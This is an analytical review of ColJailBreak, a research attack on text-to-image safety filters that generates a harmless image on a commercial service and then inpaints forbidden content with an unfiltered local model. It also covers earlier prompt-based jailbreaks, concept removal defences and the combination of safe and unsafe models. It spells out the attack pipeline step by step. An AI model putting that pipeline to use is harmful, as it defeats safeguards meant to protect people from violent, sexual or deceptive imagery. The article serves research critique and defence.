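# ColJailBreak: the generate-then-edit attack on text-to-image safety filters

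## Image safety filters and the prompt attacks on them, 2022 to early 2024

ColJailBreak, which Ma, Pang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, is an attack on the safety filters of commercial image generators. The attacker asks a service for a harmless picture, then uses a different, unfiltered model to edit unsafe content into it. These services run text-to-image models, which produce an image from a written description, called the prompt. DALL·E 2 (from OpenAI), Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all reached the public in 2022. Stable Diffusion is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's checks. The companies behind these products banned gore, sexual content and deceptive pictures of politicians. They enforced the bans largely with safety filters, which block a request based on its prompt or the finished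 image. Over the next two years, researchers probing those filters worked mostly on the wording of the prompt, and dissatisfaction with that work led to ColJailBreak.

### From prompt to picture

Nearly all the image generators of this period were diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and teaches a neural network to predict the noise, so that subtracting the prediction leaves a slightly cleaner picture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise over many steps.

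A text encoder processes the prompt. Many systems took theirs from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for an image. Training pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption, so the cosine of the angle between an image's embedding and a text's measures how well the two match. Researchers call this cosine the CLIP score.

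At every denoising step the network makes two predictions for the noisy image *x*: one that takes the prompt *p* into account, written e(x, p), and one that ignores it, e(x). The program then subtracts

e(x) + s · [e(x, p) − e(x)]

where *s* is a number above 1 that exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes. Some of the safeguards described below work by altering this expression.

Inpainting applies the same process to part of an image. The user supplies an image, a mask marking which pixels the model may redraw, and a text prompt describing what should appear there. The model fills the marked region to match its surroundings and leaves the rest unchanged. Inpainting was one of the new features of DALL·E 2 when it launched in April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2022). By the public beta that July, users could edit both generated and uploaded images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in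 beta*.

### Filters on the text and on the image

A text filter checks the prompt before the model generates an image. The simplest filters use a blocklist of words, while others compare the prompt's embedding with those of forbidden topics or run a trained classifier on the prompt. Word lists also block harmless requests. In 2022, DALL·E 2 blocked a request for "a pig with the head of a sheep". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI thought the combination of "pig" and "head" had probably triggered its anti-bullying filter.

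OpenAI did not publish the design of its filters in detail, so Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, inferred it from outside, partly by measuring the system's response times. They concluded that DALL·E 2 relied on blocklists and similarity checks. DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, put a language model in front of the image model to expand each prompt, refuse some requests outright and tone others down. When the researchers sent the same 84 hostile prompts to both systems, the filtering results differed on 19 of them, so DALL·E 3 did not simply reuse DALL·E 2's filter.

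An image filter runs a classifier on the finished picture and withholds the picture if the classifier labels it unsafe. Stable Diffusion came with one. Villa and colleagues summarise earlier reverse-engineering, which found that this filter mainly stopped sexual content and often let violent or disturbing images through. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete its filter.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several layers of safeguards. ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt, classifiers and blocklists screened the text, automatic rewriting removed the names of public figures, and further classifiers checked the output. The part most relevant to ColJailBreak is about the output classifier for sexual content. Some test images were hard to catch because only a small area of an otherwise harmless scene was offensive. OpenAI therefore made training examples by pasting an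 offensive picture into a region covering 20% of a harmless one. It also made controls with a harmless patch in the same place, so that the classifier would not just learn to detect the pasting itself.

The test for this weakness used 64 difficult images, many with small offensive regions. The classifier detected 48.4% of them without the pasted examples, 64.1% with the examples, and 78.1% with the examples and three crops of each image instead of one. OpenAI had therefore identified the problem of local unsafe content a year before ColJailBreak and partly solved it, for one category of content in images generated by its own service.

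For editing, OpenAI focused more on controlling inputs. In its 2022 system card for DALL·E 2, excerpted by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that such models could produce a wide range of deceptive and harmful content if guardrails were insufficient. On its product page, *DALL·E 2*, it promised to filter uploaded images as well as prompts. During the preview, the company also rejected uploads containing realistic faces to limit deceptive content, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It dropped that ban in September 2022, saying it had built new techniques to detect misuse, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022). In a footnote to the 2023 card, OpenAI contrasts direct editing with DALL·E 3's approach of steering the picture through detailed prompts.

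### Taking the concept out of the model

A developer can also try to keep the model itself from drawing forbidden content. One way is to clean the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, though its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filter may have removed more images of women than of men. Retraining a finished model on cleaner data takes a lot of computing. Concept removal, which takes less, changes an existing model's weights or sampling process so that the model no longer draws a given kind of content. Two concept removal methods from 2023 became standard points of comparison.

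Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the image is forming. The developer writes a text *u* describing the unwanted content, and the network makes a third noise prediction, e(x, u). The program then uses

e(x) + s · [e(x, p) − e(x) − g]

where *g* points in the direction of e(x, u) − e(x), that is, towards the unwanted content. Subtracting it pushes the picture the other way. The correction switches on only where the prompt is already drawing the image close to *u*, so ordinary prompts come out much as before.

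Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, changes the weights themselves. A frozen copy of the original model acts as teacher. For a concept *c*, the developer fine-tunes a second copy until its prediction for *c* approximates

e(x) − η · [e(x, c) − e(x)]

with η setting the strength. The fine-tuned model thus responds to the concept's name by steering away from the concept. The practical difference lies in who can undo the protection. SLD is a few lines of sampling code, which a user running the model at home can take out, whereas ESD's change travels with the weights, and reversing it takes further training. Neither method has any hold over a second model that an attacker brings along.

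### Prompts that slip past

An adversarial prompt has to pass the filter and still yield the forbidden image. This is possible because the filter and the image model are separate systems that respond differently to the same words. An early sign was the discovery in 2022 that certain nonsense words made DALL·E 2 draw particular things, such as birds or insects. Strings that worked consistently were hard to find, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* notes, but a filter looking for bad words had little basis for blocking the ones that did.

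Later attacks automated the search. SneakyPrompt queries the target service repeatedly and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to find replacements for the sensitive parts of a prompt. MMA-Diffusion avoids most of that querying by optimising the prompt against a text encoder on the attacker's own machine. A separate component works on images to get past an image filter. QF-Attack ("query-free"), which Zhuang, Zhang and Liu published in 2023, appends a few characters that shift the prompt's CLIP embedding. It was meant to show how easily Stable Diffusion's output could be derailed, so it doesn't fit neatly among filter attacks, although ColJailBreak later used it as a baseline.

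*SurrogatePrompt* (Ba, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is the closest precursor to ColJailBreak, because it also replaces the sensitive part of a prompt with something innocuous. It targeted Midjourney, which had moved from a list of banned words to an AI moderator that judged words in context. The researchers reported that methods that had worked on DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion failed on Midjourney. They attributed this to those methods exploiting quirks of CLIP, which a system built differently may not share.

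Their own method exploits a more general mismatch between the safety filter and the image model. The filter learns from examples labelled by people, so it reflects human ideas of what sounds dangerous. The image model learns from enormous numbers of picture–text pairs and picks up associations that nobody labelled. A phrase can therefore pass the filter and still lead the image model to nearly the same picture as the banned one. The attack finds the part of the prompt that causes the refusal, has a language model propose alternatives, and tries the results on the service. It then uses Midjourney's own tools for describing and varying images to produce more from whatever succeeds.

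Ba and colleagues report an 88% bypass rate for prompts placing political figures in violent scenes, and 54.3% for prompts placing them in gory scenes. These are the shares of prompts that got past the filter, not the shares of images that came out harmful. The researchers assessed the images separately and judged them a considerable hazard. For comparison, they cite SneakyPrompt's 57.15% success rate on DALL·E 2, with an average of 24.49 queries. The two services had different filters, so these rates do not show which attack is more effective. The team notified Midjourney on August 31, 2023, and Stability AI, which runs Stable Diffusion's online service, on March 25, 2024. Both companies acknowledged the findings and agreed to publication.

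OpenAI described the same weakness in its 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, using the term "visual synonyms" for harmless words that produce moderated content. It reported that early versions of the model were prone to them and concluded that input filters alone are not enough.

### How well the complaint against prompt attacks holds up

Ma and colleagues objected that optimised prompts take a lot of work to make and usually come out as meaningless symbols, which a person or a detector can spot. They added that developers can update a filter once they know the prompts, and that even if a prompt gets through, an image filter can block the unsafe image it produces.

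Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have since tested whether gibberish wording weakens an attack. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, they put several safeguards around an open model, SDXL-Turbo, and attacked them with three sets of 100 prompts for sexual content. A trained text classifier let through 10 to 15% of the plain prompts but only 0 to 5% after MMA-Diffusion rewrote them, because the unreadable wording made them easier to detect. The rewriting did help against a simple word list, raising the pass rate in one set from 9% to 27%.

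Prompts that a language model rephrased in ordinary sentences did much better. Between 23 and 29% of them passed the classifier, and 70 to 83% did after the researchers fine-tuned the language model on successful examples. So the complaint holds for MMA-Diffusion but not for prompt attacks in general. It hardly applies to SurrogatePrompt, whose prompts were already in ordinary language.

The claim that prompt attacks falter at the image filter holds up less well. In the same experiments, SneakyPrompt passed the filter 97 to 100% of the time, against 18 to 53% for plain prompts. Three things weaken this evidence somewhat. The pass rate counts every image that came through, including any that passed because they had lost their unsafe content. The filter was a small public classifier, weaker than what a large company can deploy. And three of the paper's five authors had also written SneakyPrompt.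 Still, a pass rate near 100% is hard to reconcile with the claim. Ma and colleagues themselves, in their review of earlier work, credit MMA-Diffusion with circumventing checks on the finished image.

ColJailBreak makes an argument about patching but does not measure it. Developers certainly did patch their filters. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), for example, announced improved text filters about a month after the preview began. But blocking the prompts in a published paper is easier than closing the gap that SurrogatePrompt exploited, because a language model can keep proposing new wordings.

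These success rates are out of date. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page for developers lists the model as shut down, and its successors have different filters. For *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt as a baseline in April 2026 on seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Banana Pro. Their results give some indication of how the old attacks perform today. SneakyPrompt succeeded in 20 to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt set, while asking directly for the forbidden content succeeded in 19 to 34%. On average, the attack added about three percentage points.

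Those numbers are low, but the task was unusual. The models had to render harmful text legibly inside an image, for example on a fraudulent document, and GPT-4o judged whether they had. SneakyPrompt was designed to produce scenes, so some of its failures may be garbled lettering rather than refusals. Ying and colleagues also call word substitution fragile against filters that weigh the meaning of a whole request. This fits the low numbers, although their experiment does not isolate that cause. Their own attack, which disguises the purpose of the entire request in fluent prose, averaged 65.57% on the same models.

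## Generating a harmless image and editing it afterwards, 2024

SneakyPrompt, SurrogatePrompt and the other filter attacks use disguised prompts to make the service generate the forbidden image. In ColJailBreak, the attacker has the service generate a harmless image, then adds the forbidden content with a second model on their own hardware.

### The two premises

Ma and colleagues start from the premise that a safety filter cannot reject normal prompts, because refusing them would spoil the service for ordinary users. They add that a filter checks a text or an image in isolation, without accounting for what someone may do to the picture later. Their second premise is that the editing models have no safety check. They argue that research on image editing had concentrated on creativity and fidelity and paid little attention to misuse.

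The first premise is mostly right. A service can refuse harmless prompts, as DALL·E 2 did with its sheep-headed pig, but each refusal hurts its standing with honest customers. However, ColJailBreak's prompts are not entirely ordinary, because the method replaces one sensitive word and keeps the rest of the sentence, which may include a description of a frightened person. A filter that assessed the whole scene might still block them.

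The second premise, that editing methods "cannot avoid unsafe editing", holds for the models the researchers ran but is too broad as a general claim. Two years earlier, OpenAI had promised to screen both uploads and prompts for DALL·E 2, which included an editor. The attack needs only one competent editing model that has no such check and that anyone can download. Because the attacker chooses the editor, a check in another company's product doesn't prevent the attack.

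### From the forbidden prompt to the edited picture

The method has three components. The first finds a harmless stand-in for the sensitive word. Write the original prompt as a sequence of words, P = {p₁, …, p_L}, in which one word, pᵢ, would trigger the filter. ChatGPT drafts a pool of ten substitutes, s₁ to s₁₀, each naming an object with roughly the same shape as the forbidden one. Putting each substitute in place of pᵢ gives ten prompts:

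P_k = {p₁, …, s_k, …, p_L}

The commercial model *G* turns each prompt into a base image, I_k = G(P_k).

SurrogatePrompt also replaced the sensitive part of a prompt, but it searched for wording that would still lead the service to generate something close to the banned picture. In ColJailBreak, both the substitute wording and the picture generated from it are harmless.

The second component is the edit. A segmentation model, which divides a picture into its separate objects, locates the substitute. The program builds a mask, M_k, with the value 1 for every pixel of that object and 0 everywhere else. An inpainting model *E* then redraws the masked region, with the sensitive word as its text prompt:

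U_k = E(I_k, M_k, pᵢ)

Shape matters because the new object has to fit the outline of the old one, and the people and background around it stay as the service generated them.

The third component picks a winner. The program keeps the edited picture with the highest CLIP score against the original prompt, where φ and g are CLIP's image and text encoders:

k* = argmax_k cos(φ(U_k), g(P))

Suppose the pool held only three substitutes, A, B and C, and their edited pictures scored 0.27, 0.31 and 0.24 against the original prompt (these numbers are invented). The program would keep B's picture. It would probably do so even if B's object was easy to recognise but had a visible seam around it, while C's edit was the cleanest but its object was hard to recognise, because the score measures how well a picture matches a text. Ma and colleagues write that this step makes the edit natural as well as accurate,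 but the formula rewards naturalness only to the extent that a clumsy edit also lowers the match with the text.

The step that ColJailBreak calls "collaborative optimization" uses a formula to compare finished images and pick the best one. ColJailBreak describes the formula as a loss function, but the step involves no training, since it doesn't compute a gradient, change a model's weights or use the result to improve an earlier step. MMA-Diffusion, by contrast, optimises its prompt over hundreds of iterations.

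The equations also show that the method replaces one word that stands for one object in one place, so it suits content of that kind. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a complex scene, or a prompt with several sensitive words, needs several rounds of editing, which takes longer and makes the result less coherent. If a picture is objectionable because of who appears in it or how its parts relate, there is no obvious object to swap.

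### What the service can observe

The researchers ran their experiments on two graphics processors of their own. Only the first component sends anything to an outside company.

| Step | Where it runs | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the substitutes | ChatGPT | The sensitive word, in a question about similarly shaped objects |
| Generating the base images | Commercial image service | Harmless prompts |
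| Building the mask | Attacker's machine | Nothing |
| Inpainting | Attacker's machine | Nothing |
| Scoring and choosing | Attacker's machine | Nothing |

The image service therefore receives only acceptable prompts and produces only acceptable pictures, so the attack can succeed even when the service's text and image filters work perfectly. The number of requests also reveals little. ColJailBreak generates ten pictures per target, fewer than half the queries that SneakyPrompt needed on average, and none of the ten is a failed attempt to produce forbidden content.

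The attacker already has an unfiltered image model at home, so the reason for using the commercial service must be image quality. Another group had measured how much quality the service adds.

### Combining a strong model with an unfiltered one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested the same division of labour on a wider range of tasks in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (June 2024). Ma and colleagues do not cite that paper, and they wrote that nobody had yet focused on combining generation and editing for a jailbreak.

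In the threat model of Jones and colleagues, an adversary has access to a set of models. In each round, the adversary uses everything seen so far to choose a model and a prompt, then receives an output. The adversary wins if any output passes a yes-or-no test for the malicious result they wanted, and loses after a fixed number of failed rounds. An adversary who could produce that result unaided would gain nothing from the models, so the researchers assume either that the misuse has to run automatically, on a strategy fixed in advance, or that the task is beyond human ability. They mostly study the automatic case.

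An adversary benefits from combining models with complementary strengths, such as a frontier model that is capable but refuses malicious requests and a weak open-weight model that complies but does poor work. Many malicious tasks split into a hard, harmless part and an easy, malicious part, so the adversary gives the hard part to the frontier model and the easy part to the weak one.

The image experiments used DALL-E 3 as the frontier model and Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the weak one, along with a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned to edit pictures from written instructions. The method used no mask, no pool of substitutes and no selection among candidates. The forbidden category was nudity. The researchers had ChatGPT generate three sets of 100 prompts, covering everyday activities, activities in impossible settings and yoga on a beach. An image counted as a success only if it was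 high quality, showed the right activity and contained nudity. The researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without being told which method had made each one.

| Prompt set | DALL-E 3 alone | Stable Diffusion, one step | Stable Diffusion, generate then edit | DALL-E 3, then Stable Diffusion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities | 0% | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| Impossible settings | 0% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
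| Yoga on a beach | 1% | 0% | 12% | 54% |

The last two columns give the most informative comparison. In both, the adversary generates a harmless picture and then edits it, and only the source of that picture differs. On the yoga prompts, splitting the task this way raised Stable Diffusion's rate from 0% to 12%, while starting from DALL-E 3's picture raised it to 54%. Most of the gain came from DALL-E 3's ability to draw an unusual pose or setting properly, and ColJailBreak also relies on this ability in the commercial model.

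These results warrant some caution. DALL-E 3's pictures have a recognisable look, so the labellers may sometimes have guessed which method they were judging. In the second and third sets, the researchers worded the harmless request to make the later edit easier. The set without that help had the lowest rate, although the sets differ in other ways. Stable Diffusion v1.5 was also an old model even in 2024. Jones and colleagues expect the danger to grow as editing models improve, but better open-weight models can also draw more of the picture on their own, which leaves the commercial service with less to add.

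The code experiments in the same paper show both effects. The models had to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time alone and 43% when it edited code written by Claude 3 Opus, which refused the task itself. With the same help, Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. Mistral 7B rose from 24% to 50%, the highest rate of all, so a more capable weak model does not always gain less.

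Some tasks have no obvious split into a harmless draft and a malicious edit. For those, the weak model invented related harmless tasks, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. On a set of 130 hacking scripts, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%. The combination also did better in a last experiment, on tweets meant to turn people against a politician, but GPT-4 simulated the people's reactions.

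### Whether this is a jailbreak

Ma and colleagues present their method as a jailbreak of the commercial model, but Jones and colleagues, who did nearly the same thing with DALL-E 3, call the risk "fundamentally different from jailbreaking". The disagreement affects who is responsible for fixing the problem.

The argument for calling ColJailBreak a jailbreak is that it lets someone use a company's model to make a picture the company's filters are meant to prevent. The service generates everything outside the mask, and the attacker plans the edit from the start by replacing one word of the forbidden prompt with a word chosen to make the edit easy. On this view, the filter has a design flaw because it checks each picture without accounting for later edits. The figures from Jones and colleagues support this argument, since the rate rises from 12% to 54% when DALL-E 3 supplies the first picture,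 which suggests that DALL-E 3 contributes a great deal to the misuse.

The opposing argument is that ColJailBreak is not a jailbreak, because it would work even if the filter never made a mistake and the model never produced a malicious image. All its requests would pass, since a perfect filter should allow harmless prompts and pictures. The attack might even get easier, because such a filter would not refuse innocent prompts by accident. A jailbreak exploits an error that the developer could in principle correct by updating the filter or training the model to refuse, and on this view ColJailBreak exploits no such error. Jones and colleagues accordingly say that the risk would persist with systems that nobody can jailbreak.

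A comparison by Ma and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They took base images from the web instead of from a commercial model, so there was no commercial image model to jailbreak. The results were worse, but the rest of the procedure worked as before.

Official terminology mostly supports this second reading. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The word "intended" gives the first reading some support, because the attacker means to obtain a forbidden picture. But the restriction applies to the model's outputs, and every output in ColJailBreak complies with it. The taxonomy's broader category, misuse enablement, also requires the attacker to circumvent a technical restriction.

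Vassilev and colleagues describe Crescendo, a jailbreak that leads a chatbot through a series of seemingly benign prompts until it gives a harmful answer. *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) applies a similar idea to images. In both attacks, the target model itself produces the forbidden content, so its developer has forbidden output to detect.

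The second reading better describes what happens to the filter. It does not clear the service of all responsibility, and its proponents do not say that it does. In the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) call a model safe with respect to a task if it cannot accomplish the task itself, which is how developers usually test. They argue that this kind of safety is not enough. They also reject a rival definition, on which a model is safe if it always refuses to produce malicious outputs. Under that definition, a spell-checker would be unsafe because it will correct a threatening letter, while a frontier model that makes today's open-weight models far more dangerous would count as safe. They propose treating safety as a property of all the available models together, and repeating the tests whenever a new one appears.

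Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they say models should be aligned to refuse. Such refusals offer little protection against this attack, because the commercial model never receives the harmful request and the attacker has picked an editing model that won't refuse it.

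Under either name, the attack is hard to detect. Jones and colleagues point out that a defender can see only the harmless queries sent to the frontier model, because the weak model runs where nobody is monitoring it. They suggest that platforms could screen uploads, but concede that this is expensive, requires many companies to take part, and misses anything the attacker never uploads.

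## What the ColJailBreak experiments measured

Ma and colleagues tested their attack with 205 prompts on two commercial services, then on five versions of Stable Diffusion protected by concept removal. Their main measure, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of prompts whose final picture an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe. They counted a refusal by the service as a failure and did not include human ratings in the figures.

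### The prompts and the two services

The researchers took 105 prompts from two existing collections, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) and VBCDE-100, and wrote another 100 for a new set called UnsafeEdit. Both groups of prompts cover violence, harassment, self-harm and nudity.

These prompts suit the attack unusually well. The team found the 105 by searching the collections for body terms for the nudity category and names of weapons for violence, harassment and self-harm. The prompts in those last three categories therefore mostly describe a picture with a weapon in it, and a weapon is a single object that an editing model can swap in.

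UnsafeEdit fits the attack even more closely. ChatGPT would not write unsafe prompts, so the researchers had it write variations on a harmless template sentence, then replaced the harmless words with unsafe ones by hand. Every prompt in the set therefore has a harmless counterpart, and ColJailBreak makes the same replacement in reverse. Many prompts within a category also repeat one situation in different everyday places, so 25 prompts cover less variety than 25 unrelated ones would. Ma and colleagues report no separate results for the complex scenes and multi-word prompts that they concede are harder.

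The two commercial targets were DALL·E 2, accessed mainly through its API, and what the paper calls GPT-4, accessed through the chat window. GPT-4 is a language model. ChatGPT's images came from DALL·E 3, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, and continued to do so until March 25, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's image generation capabilities* (2025). The "GPT-4" results from 2024 are therefore results for DALL·E 3 accessed through a chatbot.

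That chatbot may have put the competing attacks at a disadvantage. It rewrites prompts before passing them on, so an optimised string of characters might not have reached DALL·E 3 intact. The effect was probably small, since MMA-Diffusion did about equally well on DALL·E 2.

### Results on the commercial services

The researchers compared ColJailBreak with the prompt attacks MMA-Diffusion and QF-Attack. These are the results for GPT-4 on the existing prompts, with the number of successes in brackets:

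| Category | Prompts | MMA-Diffusion | ColJailBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 34 | 55.88% (19) | 58.82% (20) |
| Harassment | 35 | 51.42% (18) | 65.71% (23) |
| Self-harm | 11 | 45.45% (5) | 63.63% (7) |
| Nudity | 25 | 0% (0) | 72.00% (18) |
| All | 105 | 40% (42) | 65% (68) |

Only the category percentages come from Ma and colleagues. The prompt numbers, the counts and the bottom row are a reconstruction. Prompt numbers of 34, 35, 11 and 25 add up to 105 and fit all eight percentages.

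QF-Attack's percentages do not fit this split. Its 30% for harassment would be 10.5 of 35 prompts. On DALL·E 2, its rates for the existing prompts instead fit 25 prompts in every category. The team may have run QF-Attack on a different selection of prompts, or the table may contain errors. The paper does not explain the difference, so the counts below exclude QF-Attack.

ColJailBreak succeeded on 26 more prompts than MMA-Diffusion, 18 of them in the nudity category. The researchers single out self-harm, where they report a gain of more than fifteen percentage points, but this amounts to two prompts. That category has so few prompts that the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate run from about 35 to 85% for ColJailBreak and from 21 to 72% for MMA-Diffusion, so the test can hardly separate the two methods.

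The other three runs follow the same pattern. This table, again reconstructed from percentages, groups the three weapon-related categories together:

| Service and prompt set | Weapon categories: MMA-Diffusion | Weapon categories: ColJailBreak | Nudity: MMA-Diffusion | Nudity: ColJailBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, existing prompts | 42 of 80 | 50 of 80 | 0 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-4, UnsafeEdit | 46 of 75 | 51 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
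| DALL·E 2, existing prompts | 41 of 80 | 49 of 80 | 0 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| DALL·E 2, UnsafeEdit | 35 of 75 | 45 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

Across all four runs, ColJailBreak succeeded in 64 of 100 nudity attempts and MMA-Diffusion succeeded in one, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. Ma and colleagues noticed that the services filtered nudity more strictly than anything else, so an attack that never asks them for nudity has its largest advantage in that category.

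In the weapon categories, the totals are 195 and 164 out of 310, or 63% and 53%. This lead is much less certain. Each prompt is counted twice, once for each service, so the 310 attempts are not independent. On UnsafeEdit's violence prompts, the two methods tied on DALL·E 2 and differed by one prompt on GPT-4.

The choice of baselines also favors ColJailBreak. QF-Attack was not designed to bypass filters, and the researchers tested MMA-Diffusion without its component for image filters. They cite SneakyPrompt and SurrogatePrompt, which both had published results on commercial services, but did not test either. They justify their baselines by the novelty of their method, which explains why none matches it exactly but not why they left out the strongest prompt attacks.

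The experiments also omitted a simpler comparison, sending the 205 original prompts unchanged. ChatGPT refused the one in the paper's opening example, but some of the others may well have passed, particularly those asking for cartoon scenes. When Ying and colleagues ran this control on a different task in 2026, direct requests did almost as well as SneakyPrompt.

Ma and colleagues also don't report how often the services refused ColJailBreak's harmless prompts, which would have tested their premise that a filter has to let normal prompts through. Without that number, the 37 failures on GPT-4's existing prompts could be refusals, poor edits or unsafe pictures that the classifier missed. The difference matters because a refusal means the service's filter worked, whereas an attacker can redo a poor edit at home as often as they like.

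### How reliable the two classifiers are

For nudity, the researchers used NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and counted a success if it returned any of five labels. For the other categories, they used Q16, which compares a picture's CLIP embedding with two learned reference points, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested both classifiers on about 10,000 images, some from the web and some generated by AI, that three of the researchers had labelled by hand. It scored each classifier with F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe images that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1.

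| Category | Classifier | F1, real-world images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Q16 | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Harassment | Q16 | 0.517 | 0.416 |
| Self-harm | Q16 | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| Sexual content | NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |

Researchers in this field commonly flag an image if either classifier marks it as unsafe. This method had an F1 of 0.665 across the categories that the pair covers, and Qu and colleagues concluded that it needs improvement. Some of the error may come from the labels, because the human annotators agreed only moderately. The NudeNet figure also applies only roughly to ColJailBreak, because the benchmark used NudeNet to classify whole images and ColJailBreak used its body-part labels.

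On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether they report error bars or other information on statistical significance. Ma and colleagues answered yes and cited Q16's published accuracy of 96.30%, plus or minus 1.09, adding that they had used a newer version. That figure is an earlier version's accuracy on its own test data, and the *UnsafeBench* scores suggest that Q16 does considerably worse on generated pictures. The figure also doesn't show how much an ASR based on 11 or 25 prompts would change with a different set of prompts.

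Other researchers have found these tools hard to rely on. In one condition tested for *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), the attack success rate was 51% according to NudeNet, 12% according to Q16 and 1.5% according to Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. Q16 looks for different content, so its result should differ somewhat, but NudeNet and the built-in filter both specialise in sexual images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 because the detector flags too many harmless images at lower settings. The paper calls NudeNet and Q16 "legacy detectors" and advises against reading either one's scores in isolation. The ColJailBreak paper gives no threshold for NudeNet.

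These errors probably do not overturn ColJailBreak's lead on nudity, though its exact success rate of 64% is less certain. MMA-Diffusion succeeded only once in 100 attempts, which suggests that NudeNet was not flagging pictures indiscriminately, at least where the service returned a picture.

Q16 poses a bigger problem. It flagged MMA-Diffusion's output for about half the weapon-related prompts, yet Ma and colleagues say this output often has little to do with the request. In one of their examples, the prompt describes an armed man in a café, but MMA-Diffusion's picture shows only the café. Either many of these pictures were unsafe in ways the prompts didn't request, or Q16 flagged harmless ones.

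ColJailBreak's harmless prompts often keep the frightened bystander and the tense scene, and Q16 scores the whole picture, so it may have flagged some base images before the edit. If it did, the attack's successes include edits that did not change the result. Running Q16 on the base images would have helped to show how much the edits mattered, but the researchers do not report that check.

The classifiers probably also miss some unsafe images. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs often miss unsafe content in an artistic style. To confirm this, they turned correctly flagged photographs into increasingly painterly versions, and Q16 and NudeNet generally did worse on them. Several of ColJailBreak's existing prompts ask for paintings or cartoons, so the count may leave out some real successes for every method.

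### What the CLIP scores add

The CLIP score is a partial measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, which neither classifier measures. On GPT-4 with existing violence prompts, ColJailBreak scored 0.3078 and MMA-Diffusion 0.2029. The difference was at least as large for harassment and self-harm. These results support the claim that ColJailBreak's pictures follow the original prompt more closely.

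However, the comparison is biased in ColJailBreak's favor, because ColJailBreak picks each picture from ten candidates using the same score that is later used to grade it. If the ten scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The paper doesn't give the standard deviation, but if it were 0.02, selection alone would add about 0.03 to the average score.

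That would explain less than a third of the lead over MMA-Diffusion on GPT-4's violence prompts. It could explain most of the lead over QF-Attack on UnsafeEdit, where ColJailBreak led by less than 0.03 in four of the six comparisons outside nudity and trailed slightly in one. The table leaves the score blank where a method produced no unsafe image, so the scores also seem to cover only pictures that the classifiers flagged. If so, QF-Attack's average for violence on DALL·E 2 rests on three pictures. A fairer test would choose the winner with CLIP and have people, or an unrelated model, grade the match.

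### The tests against concept removal

In a second set of experiments, the base images came from versions of Stable Diffusion with concept removal. One used Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and four used Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), at settings from weak to maximum. The following figures are averages of the four published category rates on UnsafeEdit:

| Defence | MMA-Diffusion | QF-Attack | ColJailBreak |
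|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 37% | 36% | 61% |
| SLD, weak | 26% | 32.5% | 51% |
| SLD, medium | 18% | 20% | 50% |
| SLD, strong | 13% | 10% | 43% |
| SLD, maximum | 7% | 6.5% | 38% |

ColJailBreak had the highest rate in 38 of 40 comparisons, counting each category and prompt set separately. Both exceptions were on self-harm prompts from UnsafeEdit, where QF-Attack led by 64% to 56% against ESD (a difference of two prompts) and by 56% to 52% against the weak SLD setting (a difference of one prompt).

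The experiment properly tests the defences against the two prompt attacks, because the protected model has to draw the forbidden content itself. ColJailBreak asks the protected model only for a harmless picture, so ESD could have erased its target perfectly and the result might have been the same. Ma and colleagues explain ColJailBreak's lead in much the same way, saying that the model need not recognise the unsafe concept and only has to produce an image that is easy to edit. The ColJailBreak column therefore mostly measures how editable the pictures remain after concept removal.

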